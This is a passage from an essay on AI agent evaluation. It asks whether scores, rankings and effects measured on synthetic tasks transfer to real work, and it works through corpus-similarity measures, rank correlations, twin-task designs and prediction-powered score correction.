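SkillForgeBench tests agents on its 842 tasks both with and without the skill, a comparison that the study of instruction files lacks. With the skill, the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion for the finished work rose by 19.2 points, compared with 5.8 points for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These figures probably overstate the skill's benefit, because the criteria tend to reward whatever the skill adds. A model drafted them by comparing a run that used the skill with one that didn't. Two experts then revised the drafts, which may have reduced the bias but probably didn't remove it.

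The difference between the two models may also come largely from the all-or-nothing marking. The skills raised the share of individual criteria that models met by similar amounts, between 5.1 and 7.4 percentage points. If a task has ten independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting each one from 86% to 92% raises the chance of meeting all ten from 22% to 43%. The same increase from 70% to 76% raises the chance of meeting all ten only from 3% to 6%.

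### Can the faults be repaired?

A defender of real corpora could reply that researchers can repair all these faults, but however careful they are, they can't make an invented task into one that somebody needed done. Researchers can rewrite a bad test, collect tasks from neglected occupations, and run an agent with and without an instruction. OpenAI says AI models now make it practical to inspect tests and solutions in far more detail than before.

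The history of SWE-bench is discouraging, though. The three rounds of expert review described above involved more than 7,300 assessments of problems, yet OpenAI now recommends neither benchmark. The reviews were useful, since OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release. But a repaired benchmark can still contain many faults, and contamination continues after the repair.

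Repairs can also make a task less realistic. The obvious way to fix an incomplete description is to add the missing requirement, but that makes it less like the sparse developer requests that Kim and colleagues studied. Enough of these repairs turn a real corpus into a clean one. Letting the agent ask a question, or accepting any sensible solution, would be more faithful but is much harder to build.

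Designers can partly fix an invented task's lack of realism. Experts can write the procedures, as they did for the later edition of SOP-Bench, and designers can add ambiguous names, missing records and tools that fail. But designers can't add complications that nobody has thought of, and they would be unlikely to invent one like the Texas health centre's unexplained second insurance check.

The reply is therefore right that real material can reveal problems the designer didn't know to look for. This is a good reason to collect real tasks, even those too ambiguous to score, but it doesn't make a real corpus better evidence for every claim. A company that wants to know how often an agent will succeed should prefer its own recent tasks to an invented set, provided it can judge the results properly. But a collection of real procedures that differ in many ways can't replace a clean experiment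 on the effect of length.

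## How can transfer be tested?

The obvious test is to run the same agents on synthetic and real tasks and compare their scores. But real tasks are expensive to run and mark, and two average scores don't explain why they differ. Researchers have several other methods, which need different material and answer different questions:

| Method | Material needed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
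| Compare the corpora | Both sets of tasks and, ideally, a few agents | How does the synthetic corpus differ from the real one? |
| Compare rankings | Ten or more agents, run on both corpora | Do both corpora put the agents in the same order? |
| Twin tasks | Versions of the same tasks that differ only in chosen respects | Does a change have the same effect in messy tasks as in clean ones? |
| Correct the score | Synthetic versions of many real tasks, and real results for a few | How often would the agent succeed at the real tasks? |

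### Comparing the corpora

Companies often build a synthetic corpus because they can't test on their own records, which may contain personal data or be too few. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how well such a corpus replaces the original, covering validity, fidelity and diversity.

Validity is the share of tasks whose reference tool calls or answers satisfy the instruction. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic tasks resemble the real ones. Diversity is how much the tasks differ from one another.

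A corpus can be diverse without being faithful to real tasks. One measure of diversity is the entropy of the mix of task types, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of tasks of type i. The clean refund corpus has 20 orders for each of its five routes, so its entropy is log 5, or about 1.61, the highest possible for five types. If nine in ten of the shop's real requests follow one route and the other four routes share the rest equally, the entropy of the real requests is only 0.46.

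Tool-usage match compares how often each tool appears in the two corpora:

TUM = ½ Σ |p_f − q_f|

Here p_f is tool f's share of all calls in the real data and q_f is its share in the synthetic data. The distance runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no tools in common). Suppose 50% of the shop's real calls look up an order, 30% search the policy and 20% pay a refund, while the synthetic shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The distance is ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

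This measure doesn't depend on the order of the calls, so it can't distinguish checking the policy before paying from checking it afterwards. A separate planning measure compares which tool comes next after each sequence of earlier calls, giving more weight to sequences that are common in the real data.

Two further measures require running some agents on both corpora. Task difficulty difference is the average gap between an agent's real and synthetic success rates, ignoring the sign:

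TDD = (1/h) Σ |sⱼ − s′ⱼ|

There are h agents, and agent j has a success rate of sⱼ on the real tasks and s′ⱼ on the synthetic ones. Ranking divergence is Spearman's correlation between the two orders of agents:

RD = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here dⱼ is the difference between agent j's two ranks. Despite its name, a higher value means closer agreement.

In one test, three agents succeeded at 100%, 63.6% and 96.0% of the original tasks, and at 100%, 56.4% and 64.4% of the tasks in a synthetic version. The average gap is about 13 points, but the agents rank in the same order on both versions, so the rank correlation is 1. A company that looked only at the ranking wouldn't know that the third agent went from failing one task in 25 to failing more than one in three.

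Wang and colleagues also degraded corpora deliberately to see how the measures responded. In one experiment, they hid a share of the words in 225 conversations about tourist attractions and had a language model fill the gaps. These are some of the results:

| Words hidden | Planning distance (three-step) | Difficulty difference, in points | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
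| 30% | 0.134 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.048 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.167 | 14.7 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.135 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.346 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

More capable models still mostly beat less capable ones when the tasks changed and the tool-planning patterns moved away from the original. The last row has the largest planning distance but the smallest difference in difficulty, which supports the researchers' conclusion that no single measure is enough.

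The ranking results are weak evidence, however. The agents used only three models, with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three agents have six possible orders, so a random ranking would agree perfectly one time in six and have a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, also wrote the reference tool calls and answers for these altered tasks, which may have favoured it.

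The "real" data were also benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a synthetic corpus matches a company's records. The rankings were also less stable on the other two benchmarks. On BFCL, hiding even 10% of the words lowered the correlation to 0.5. On ACP, a set of 260 planning questions, the rank correlation was still 1.0 even when the researchers replaced all the questions with copies of a single one, although success rates were off by 45.5 points on average.

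The measures are more useful for finding faults in a corpus. In a case study, Wang and colleagues started with a corpus that had too few tasks about sport, food and some other subjects. They first changed keywords in existing tasks, turning a request for "art attractions" into one for "sporting attractions". Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82, because the assistant's next line might still ask whether the user preferred museums or concerts. Generating new conversations with a stronger model raised diversity to 0.70 and kept validity at 0.99.

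A small distance between corpora doesn't guarantee that their results will agree. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 sets of synthetic faces with real ones. By a standard statistical distance, one set, CemiFace, was closer to the real photographs than another, Vec2Face. But when 24 recognition models were ranked on each set, the Vec2Face ranking was much closer to the rankings on real benchmarks. The researchers conclude that a low distance is necessary for a good benchmark but not sufficient.

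A company that has real requests but no agreed answers to them can still train a classifier to tell the real requests from synthetic ones. The distance between the two sets is then 1 − 2e, where e is the classifier's error rate. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. In *SynQuE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested this and similar measures for choosing synthetic training data, not for choosing a test. They also warn that measures that reduce each task to a fixed-length list of numbers may work poorly for long tasks.

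Such a classifier may also detect differences that don't matter. It could easily separate formal synthetic requests from casual real ones, but casual wording alone had no significant effect on coding agents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Researchers have to run agents to find out which differences matter.

### Comparing rankings

Researchers validate a new benchmark by comparing it with established ones, usually by running the same models on both and calculating a rank correlation (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024, *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*). Another version of the paper, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, reports that there is no standard procedure for this and that overlooked choices of method can significantly change the result.

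The number of agents compared affects how precisely a test can measure agreement between two rankings. If two rankings of n agents are unrelated, the standard error of Spearman's correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.50 for five agents, 0.33 for ten and 0.27 for fifteen. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring how persuasive models are, repeats advice to use at least ten models. It uses fifteen, which is enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but not to measure agreement precisely. With fifteen agents, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

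Comparisons of only a few models can look more informative than they are. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of models in European languages, reports a Kendall correlation of 0.60 between its ranking of five models and the ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Eight of the ten pairs of models were in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so the paper rightly calls its correlations "descriptive rather than significant".

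The choice of agents matters as well as the number. Almost any two tests will rank a leading model above one with 3 billion parameters, so including many such pairs raises the correlation. A company choosing between two leading agents needs to know whether the corpora rank closely matched agents the same way. It may learn very little about this from a correlation of 0.95 across agents of all sizes.

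Researchers can check how much a correlation depends on particular agents by bootstrapping, which means recalculating it on many random resamples of the agents. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used 10,000 resamples. Most of their correlations between accuracy scores were above 0.9, but the 95% intervals for two of the synthetic sets extended below zero. This can happen when a correlation depends mostly on one or two very weak models.

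They also judged their synthetic sets against how well real benchmarks agree with one another, which is a sensible standard. Agents wouldn't rank identically on two collections of real refund requests, so it would be unreasonable to reject a synthetic corpus because its rankings differ just as much from those on one of the real collections.

A high correlation doesn't show that two benchmarks measure the same skill. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. The most likely explanation is that some models are better at most things.

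General ability can produce this agreement by itself. Suppose it correlates at 0.9 with scores on synthetic refund tasks and at 0.9 with scores on real ones, and the other factors affecting the two scores are unrelated. The two scores will then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the tests share nothing specific to refunds.

Shared format may have a similar effect. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) compared 32 models on 89 benchmarks and found uniformly high correlations in performance, although the questions were only moderately similar in meaning. The paper suggests that performance may depend more on surface features, such as question format, than benchmark users assume.

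Even a company that only wants the best agent has reason to care why the rankings agree, because agreement based on general ability is likely to fail when the agents are about equally able, or when a developer has trained one of them specially for refunds. The company can check whether general ability explains the agreement by adding an unrelated benchmark, such as a mathematics exam. If the exam predicts the ranking on real refunds as well as the synthetic refund corpus does, the corpus has added nothing to the company's choice.

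*EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can build benchmarks, adds three checks. It calculates the share of model pairs that the new benchmark and the reference benchmark put in the same order, counting a tie on the new benchmark as an error if the reference separates the models. It tests agreement on models that were not used to build the new benchmark. It also checks whether the new scores keep the scale and separation of the reference scores, since a benchmark can rank agents correctly and still make a large difference between them look trivial.

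### Twin tasks in clean and messy versions

To test whether an effect transfers, researchers have to make the same change in both settings. Rank correlations don't test this. In the first section's table, the agents ranked in the same order in both corpora, although a longer procedure hurt their performance far more in one than in the other.

Suppose a designer wants to know how much the shop's own vocabulary harms an agent. They take one order with one right answer and write four versions of the task. Two use neutral terms, and two use house terms such as RFND_AMT and "a bounce". For each vocabulary there is a clean version, in which the agent sees only the relevant order, and a messy one, in which it has to find that order among 40 and the customer ignores some of its questions. The designer does the same for many other orders. These are invented success rates, in per cent:

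| | Neutral terms | House terms | Cost of house terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
| Messy | 65 | 35 | 30 points |
| Cost of mess | 15 points | 35 points | |

House terms lower scores by 10 points in clean tasks and 30 in messy ones, so a designer who tested only clean tasks would greatly underestimate the harm. Measuring vocabulary and mess separately wouldn't solve the problem. On their own, house terms lower the clean, neutral score of 80 by 10 points and mess lowers it by 15. Adding those drops together predicts a score of 55 for messy tasks with house terms, but the actual score is 35.

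Statisticians call the extra 20-point loss an interaction. It could arise because an agent can often recover from an unclear name by asking the customer, who may not reply in the messy version. The relative loss was also larger in messy tasks, where house terms reduced success by 46% of its original level, compared with about 13% in clean ones.

The planning experiments that replaced ordinary words with neutral ones covered only the clean half of such a table. Kim and colleagues varied the completeness of requests but not the names in the code. In its file-search task, METR changed the file names and the instructions together, which is like comparing only the top left and bottom right scores. In the invented example, that comparison would show a 45-point fall, but not how much of it came from vocabulary, mess or the combination.

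An interaction takes more tasks to measure than a simple effect. If each of the four scores came from a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 6 points for the drop in score caused by house terms in clean tasks and 9 for the interaction. The 95% interval for the interaction would run from about 2 to 38 points. Using the same orders in all four versions usually narrows this interval, because the designer can calculate the interaction for each order and average the results, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between orders. Even then, halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

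The versions also have to match in everything except the feature being tested. If the neutral version defines every term but the house version leaves "status 7" unexplained, the comparison measures missing information as well as vocabulary. The designer can avoid this by including the same definitions in both. Adding mess must leave the right answer unchanged, which rules out the contradiction between Sections 2 and 7 of the shop's policy. And if an agent already fails nearly every messy task, house terms can't lower its score much further, so they will appear harmless.

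Comparing well-matched versions of the same tasks gives good evidence of what caused a difference in scores, but only for the agents, tasks and kinds of mess included. If the designer invents the mess, the messy tasks may still be unlike real ones. It would be better to start with real requests and records, keep them as the messy version with in-house terms, and then make the other three versions: messy with neutral terms, clean with in-house terms, and clean with neutral terms. One of the four scores then comes from real tasks. This takes more work, because someone has to establish the right answer to each real request and tidy the request without changing that answer. The same design can test the effect of a procedure's length, with short and long versions in place of the two vocabularies.

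### Correcting a synthetic score with a few real tasks

A company may want to know how often an agent would succeed at its real tasks. Suppose the shop picks 1,050 of last year's refund requests at random and makes a synthetic twin of each, which a program can mark. Testing the agent on the real versions is slower because it requires a safe copy of the shop's systems and a staff member to decide on the right outcome, so the shop does this for only 50 requests, also chosen at random.

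The shop can use these 50 pairs to estimate how far the synthetic scores are off, and apply the correction to the other 1,000. This is an example of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For N synthetic results and n pairs, the calculation is:

estimate = mean of the N synthetic results − mean of (synthetic − real) over the n pairs

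Suppose the agent succeeds at 70% of the 1,000 synthetic tasks. On the 50 pairs, it succeeds at 72% of the synthetic versions and 54% of the real ones, a gap of 18 points. The estimate for real tasks is therefore 70 − 18 = 52%.

On average the method gives the right answer even if the synthetic tasks are much too easy. Its precision depends on whether the agent tends to pass and fail the same requests in both forms. With b pairs that it passes only in synthetic form and c that it passes only in real form, the variance of the gap is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². The standard error also includes a small amount of uncertainty from the N synthetic tasks. Both of these splits would produce the same 18-point gap:

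| Evidence | Variance of the gap | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 pairs pass only in synthetic form, 3 only in real form | 0.268 | 7.5 |
| 9 pairs pass only in synthetic form, none only in real form | 0.148 | 5.6 |
| The 50 real results alone | – | 7.0 |

The method improves precision only if the gap varies less than the real results do, and their variance here is 0.248. The synthetic tasks help with the 9–0 split, where the shop would need about 79 real tasks to get the same precision without them. With the 12–3 split, the shop would have done better to ignore the 1,000 synthetic tasks.

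Generating more synthetic tasks would reduce the standard error only a little. Even with an unlimited number, it would still be 7.3 points with the 12–3 split and 5.4 with the 9–0 split, because the uncertainty from the 50 pairs would remain. The shop would gain more from making better twins or testing more real requests.

Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *PPI++*, address the risk that inaccurate predictions make the result worse. They choose how heavily to rely on the predictions according to how good they are. The idea is easier to see if we rearrange the calculation:

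estimate = real mean on the pairs − λ × (synthetic mean on the pairs − synthetic mean on the rest)

When λ is 1, the estimate is 54 − (72 − 70) = 52%, as before. The agent's higher synthetic score on the 50 pairs suggests they were slightly easier than the rest, so the calculation lowers the real score. When λ is 0, the calculation ignores the synthetic tasks. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed λ keeps the estimate unbiased, and a suitable one makes its variance no larger than that of the real results alone. For the 12–3 split, the best λ is about 0.43, which gives an estimate of 53.1% with a standard error of about 6.5 points.

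The pairs and the other synthetic tasks must represent the same population of tasks. Suppose the shop replaced the 1,000 twins with 1,000 orders from a generator that produces many easy cases, and the agent succeeded on 85% of those orders. With λ at 1, the estimate would become 85 − 18 = 67%. The correction measures only the gap between two versions of the same request, so it can't remove the error caused by the generator's easier requests.

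Existing benchmarks are therefore poor substitutes for the 1,000 twins. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) point out that a benchmark's prompts are generally not a random sample of the real uses someone cares about, because those uses vary between users.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tried the method in robotics with simulated and physical trials, and call their version SureSim. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, they tested a robot arm on picking up about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and a simulated copy of each. They then calculated how many physical trials alone would give an interval as narrow as the one from 60 pairs plus the extra simulations.

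| Controller and test | Correlation between real and simulated results | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General controller, three easier starting positions | About −0.05 | None |

The simulator was useful in one test of the general controller but useless in another, so a company can't assume that a synthetic corpus will help with one set of tasks because it helped with a different set. In the last row, the controller did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained. The same problem could arise with an agent that succeeds at nearly all of a shop's refunds.

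Badithela and colleagues made the pairs more informative by averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point. The shop could similarly run the agent several times on each synthetic twin, because a single pass or fail depends partly on luck. It would have to do this for all the twins, including the 1,000 without real results.

They met the same-population condition only approximately. They took their extra simulated objects from a separate collection of more than 2,100 and removed those without a counterpart among the real objects. Robotics researchers have long relied on simulators, yet in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other machines, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) say that whether a pass in simulation transfers is "rarely measured".

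The method also treats the real results as correct. If staff wrongly mark every refund without an explanatory note as a failure, the correction will bring the estimate closer to that mistaken standard.

The same calculation can estimate an effect instead of a score if the tasks come in suitable pairs. For each of the 50 requests, the shop would run a short and a long procedure in both real and synthetic form, and use the difference between the short and long results in each form. This takes twice as many real runs, and the difference between two pass/fail results tends to vary more than a single result, so 50 requests may well be too few. But it would estimate how much the longer procedure lowers success on the shop's own requests, which neither a similarity score nor a rank correlation can do.

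## What have direct comparisons found?

Researchers in several fields have run the same systems on invented and real material and compared the results. Few were agents, and most were language models answering single questions, models that process video, robot controllers, or neural networks that clean up seismic recordings. These studies help show when results transfer, but their percentages can't predict how well an agent would perform in a shop.

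### Scores

Language models now write many benchmark questions, and these questions may be too easy. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) examines this using two reading tests with human-written questions. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage. Language models wrote new versions of both. Many of the new questions were valid, but models scored higher on them than on the originals.

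The original questions didn't come from real work either, because people wrote them for a test. DROP's writers also had to write questions that a reading model of the time got wrong, so some of the difficulty was deliberate. The study shows that models and careful human writers produce tests of different difficulty, but it doesn't compare either test with questions that somebody needed answered.

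Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, compared model-written test data with existing datasets for three language tasks. The generated data reliably showed how well different methods identified what a user wants, such as to cancel an order, but was less reliable for the harder task of picking out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The researchers also found that smaller models had an advantage on data they had generated themselves, but didn't find this with larger models.

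Synthetic material can also be harder than real material. *SPBENCH* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks that process seismic data, the recordings of reflected sound waves that oil and gas companies use to map underground rock. It measured, in decibels, how much of the true signal each network recovered. Every network did worse on field data than on simulated data at filling in missing recordings, by a median of 2.7 decibels, but better at separating overlapping recordings, by a median of 5.6 decibels. The researchers caution that these gaps partly reflect how they constructed the reference answers.

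The agent studies described earlier also found gaps in both directions. GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often with simulated customers than with people, while two of the three agents in the SynAE example did worse on the synthetic tasks than on the originals. A company therefore can't correct a synthetic score by a standard amount and has to measure the gap on some of its own tasks.

### Rankings

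#### Looking up values and running database queries

*S3Eval* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a task with almost no meaning can rank language models the way a realistic one does. A program generates tables with random English nouns as column names and random strings and numbers in the cells. The model must work out what an SQL query would return when run on a table. One query, for example, returns the smallest value in a column called "skeptic".

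The researchers compared this with WikiTableQuestions, in which models answer ordinary English questions about tables. The rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.94. But for this comparison they matched the difficulty by using SQL queries that corresponded to the WikiTableQuestions questions. The two tests therefore contained much the same questions, one in SQL and the other in English, so they are closer to two versions of one task than to a synthetic corpus and an independent real one.

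The paper also lists scores for 29 models on randomly generated queries. Those scores give a Kendall correlation with WikiTableQuestions of about 0.82. That is still high, but partly because the models range so widely, from one with a billion parameters to GPT-4.

The two tests put 37 pairs of models in opposite orders, and 28 of those pairs consist of a general-purpose model and a model trained mainly on computer code. In all 28, the code model did better on the SQL queries and worse on the English questions. For example, StarCoder-7B, a code model, and InternLM-20B, a general-purpose model, scored about the same on the random SQL queries (32.4% and 32.3%), but on WikiTableQuestions they scored 33.3% and 49.4%. Among the 19 general-purpose models alone, the correlation between scores on the two tests is 0.94.

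A company comparing agents could run into the same problem if one developer has trained its agent on tasks in the synthetic corpus's format. That agent may rank too high, even if the corpus ranks the others correctly.

Lei and colleagues also tried a simpler synthetic task, in which the model has to return the value for one key from a list of key-value pairs. They report that scores on this task had a low correlation with scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, but they show the result only in a graph. They think the task was too simple. If most models can find the value, the remaining differences in score are a poor guide to which models reason better.

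Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about long documents in *HELMET*, which tested 59 models. They found that a model's success at finding one fact hidden in a long text doesn't reliably predict how well it does at more realistic tasks, such as summarising. They also found low correlations between the different kinds of realistic task, so no single synthetic test could match the model rankings on all of them.

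These were all tests of language models without tools, and the 29 models in S3Eval's ranking comparison date from 2023 or earlier.

#### Simulated and real video

*SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models combine information from several videos. The videos come from simulators, so the researchers know each object's exact position and speed. The eight tasks include putting shuffled clips in order, counting objects across videos without counting any twice, and deciding which object moves fastest.

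Researchers ran 17 openly available models on SYNCR and on two tasks from MVU-Eval, a benchmark that uses real footage. The Spearman correlations between the models' rankings on the two benchmarks were 0.86 for temporal reasoning and 0.92 for comparing videos. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so the researchers also controlled for model size, which lowered the correlations to 0.78 and 0.87.

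The rankings were similar even though the scores were very different. The 17 models averaged between 23.8% and 37.5% on SYNCR, where guessing would give about 24%, and scored between 14.0% and 70.5% on the real temporal-reasoning questions. Qwen3-VL 32B had the highest score on both. A synthetic test can evidently put models in roughly the right order even when it is so hard that its scores don't predict their scores on real questions.

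However, the average over eight tasks hides large differences between them. In correlations calculated from the published scores, clip ordering alone predicts temporal reasoning on real footage as well as the full average does (about 0.87), while the fastest-object task has a correlation of about −0.24. Models scored from 21.6% to 66.8% on clip ordering, so the task clearly separated them. On the fastest-object task, they all scored between 17.2% and 29.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they showed hardly any skill to rank.

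Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that general skill at understanding video could produce these correlations. They treat the agreement as evidence that models don't rank differently on SYNCR and on real footage, not as proof that both benchmarks test the same ability. The comparison also leaves out the four commercial models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 64.5% on SYNCR. It is therefore unclear whether SYNCR would rank the leading models as accurately as it ranks the openly available ones.

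#### Simulated and real seismic recordings

Liu and colleagues found that the rankings of methods on simulated and field data agreed much less in some seismic tasks than in others. They tested 24 methods, though not every method on every task. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. For comparison, it also shows the correlation between rankings on the mildest and most severe simulated versions of a task, where the paper reports it.

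| Task | Simulated and field data | Mildest and most severe simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random noise | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Fill in missing recordings | 0.49 | – |
| Remove ground roll (strong waves that travel along the surface) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Separate overlapping recordings | 0.24 | 0.87 |

For ground roll, switching from simulated to field data changed the ranking about as much as making the simulated waves stronger. The low correlation of 0.38 therefore doesn't show that simulated data were the problem. The ranking may depend on how strong the interference is, in which case a simulated test at the right strength might agree better with field data.

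For overlapping recordings, by contrast, the ranking of networks hardly changed as the simulated task got harder but changed a great deal on field data. The best network was still the same in both settings. For missing recordings, none of the top three networks on simulated data was in the top three on field data.

Two features of this study limit its relevance to agents. Liu and colleagues trained each network separately for each setting, so they tested whether the same design does well in both, not whether a network trained on simulated data works in the field. Some of the field data were also partly artificial, because the researchers added noise to real recordings or removed parts of them in order to have a known answer.

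#### Simulated and physical robots

In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues describe the SIMPLER project, which tested robot controllers on physical robots and in simulated versions of the same set-ups. They adjusted the simulated arm to respond to commands as the physical one did, and used images of the real scene to make the simulation look similar. They report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

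They also measured ranking errors weighted by how much each one matters. When simulation ranks two controllers in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates. The measure takes the largest penalty for each controller and averages these over all controllers. The penalty is 1 percentage point if the two controllers succeed 80% and 79% of the time, and 30 points if they succeed 80% and 50% of the time. This measure would be more useful to a company choosing an agent than a rank correlation, which penalizes both mistakes equally.

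SIMPLER's success depended on reproducing particular robots and scenes, so it doesn't justify confidence in simulators generally.

#### What separates high agreement from low

The correlations in these studies aren't directly comparable because they use different measures. SYNCR's Spearman correlation is 0.86, while the Kendall correlation for random seismic noise is 0.73. SYNCR's Kendall correlation, calculated from the published scores, is also 0.73.

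The clearest difference is whether the synthetic task separates strong systems from weak ones. Looking up a value was probably too easy to separate them, and identifying the fastest object was too hard. Putting clips in order was hard enough that weak models had to guess, but strong models still did well.

Agreement also seems better when the synthetic task requires the same operations as the real one. Running a query and answering a question about a table both involve finding rows, comparing values and adding numbers, whereas finding one hidden fact involves much less than summarising a document. Since S3Eval's tables look nothing like real ones, this suggests that designers should think more about what the agent has to do than about whether the material looks real.

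The choice of systems also matters. S3Eval and SYNCR both included very small models, which makes high correlations easier to obtain, and S3Eval's ranking was much less reliable when it included both code models and general ones. None of the studies varied one of these factors while keeping the others the same, so the explanations are plausible but not established.

### Effects

#### Supplying an agent with the right instructions

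Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCenter*, come closest to testing whether an effect found with invented material also appears with real material. They built a library of 216,938 skills (written instructions or advice for agents) and wanted to know when skills help. They tested four language models under the same four conditions:

- no skills
- three skills found by a keyword search of the library
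- three irrelevant skills of similar length
- the one skill that the task required.

The irrelevant skills show whether extra text changes the result regardless of what it says.

The researchers first invented 260 small tasks, each with an arbitrary rule, such as an unusual way to calculate a checksum (a number used to detect copying errors). Only the accompanying skill explained the rule. Each of the four models attempted between 43 and 210 of the tasks. They all scored 0% without the right skill and between 72% and 100% with it.

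They then made 18 tasks from skills in the library that came from scientific papers. Each task required details of a study, such as the dose of a chemical or the number of participants. Scores were again 0% in the first three conditions. With the right skill, the models succeeded in 50 of 72 attempts (69%).

| Model | Invented rules, right skill supplied | Details from papers, right skill supplied |
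|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 72% |

The direction of the effect transferred for all four models, but three of them gained much less with the details from papers. The ranking also changed, with Claude Haiku 4.5 moving from last to second. But Haiku was only two tasks ahead of Sonnet out of 18, which could easily be chance.

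Keyword search scored zero in both tests, but for different reasons. With the invented rules, it was certain to fail because the researchers hadn't put those rules in the library. With the details from papers, the right skill was there, but the search covered only titles and subject areas and returned irrelevant results, such as a guide to a machine-learning tool. Sha and colleagues say the later test corroborates their conclusion from the invented rules, that retrieval was the bottleneck. It does support the claim that models can use a skill once they have it, but the two search failures need different fixes. The first requires adding the missing skills to the library, which wouldn't help with the second, where the library needs a better search.

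The researchers chose tasks that were impossible without the right skill, so this test could not have shown that skills do harm or make no difference on tasks a model can already do. They tested easier tasks separately, on a large pool of programming and data problems. Skills found by keyword search did no better than irrelevant ones on these problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 87% without skills to 83% with them. Real skills did help in SkillForgeBench, where agents could already do some of the work. The benefit evidently depends on how much the agent needs the information, so a test that always withholds something essential will exaggerate the benefit.

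The "real" material in Sha and colleagues' test was also only partly real, because a language model wrote the skills from the papers and the researchers wrote the tasks. The models had one attempt and no tools, so they weren't working as agents. Copying a dose from a page is also much easier to check, and probably easier to do, than using a skill to carry out a job. The test doesn't show whether a skill would help an agent process a refund, or whether a longer procedure or a different vocabulary would have the same effect in real work as in a clean task.

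A better comparison would use the same job with an invented rule and with a real company rule. The researchers could put both rules in the library under equally clear titles and have an agent find and apply each one. They could then see whether any difference came from search, the rule itself or the rest of the job.

#### Where the answer is in a long text

Language models often do worse when the information they need is in the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported this for questions about several documents and for looking up values in a list. Lei and colleagues found the same pattern in their random tables, where ChatGPT and CodeLlama did better when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input than in the middle.

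Value-lookup tasks seem to rank models poorly by reasoning ability, but they revealed an effect that also occurs when models read documents. This is good evidence that rankings and effects can transfer separately. It doesn't show that the effect is the same size in each kind of material, and newer models may be less affected.

Other effects may depend on the random material. Lei and colleagues expected ChatGPT to do worse when a query had more conditions, but it didn't. They suspect that the model was matching strings instead of checking the logic of every condition. If so, each extra condition may have provided another rare string that pointed to the right row. In a real table, where hundreds of rows might contain "yes" or "London", an extra condition would help much less and could make the task harder. The result from random tables therefore doesn't show that extra conditions are harmless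 in a company's database.

SIMPLER provides some evidence from robotics. It changed features such as the lighting and background, and found that controllers' sensitivity to these changes in simulation reflected their sensitivity in the real world. Agent benchmarks need this kind of comparison, with the same change made in both settings.

### Training on synthetic tasks

Some developers train agents on synthetic tasks and report better results on other benchmarks. These studies test whether training on a corpus improves an agent. They don't test whether an agent's score on that corpus predicts how well it will do elsewhere, and a corpus that is useful for training could still be a poor predictor.

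In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a family of web-browsing agents. GPT-5.4 attempted tasks on live websites and six artificial ones, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. The researchers built the artificial sites so that agents could practise actions that would be unsafe on live sites, such as sending a message. They trained smaller models on the attempts that passed three automatic checks.

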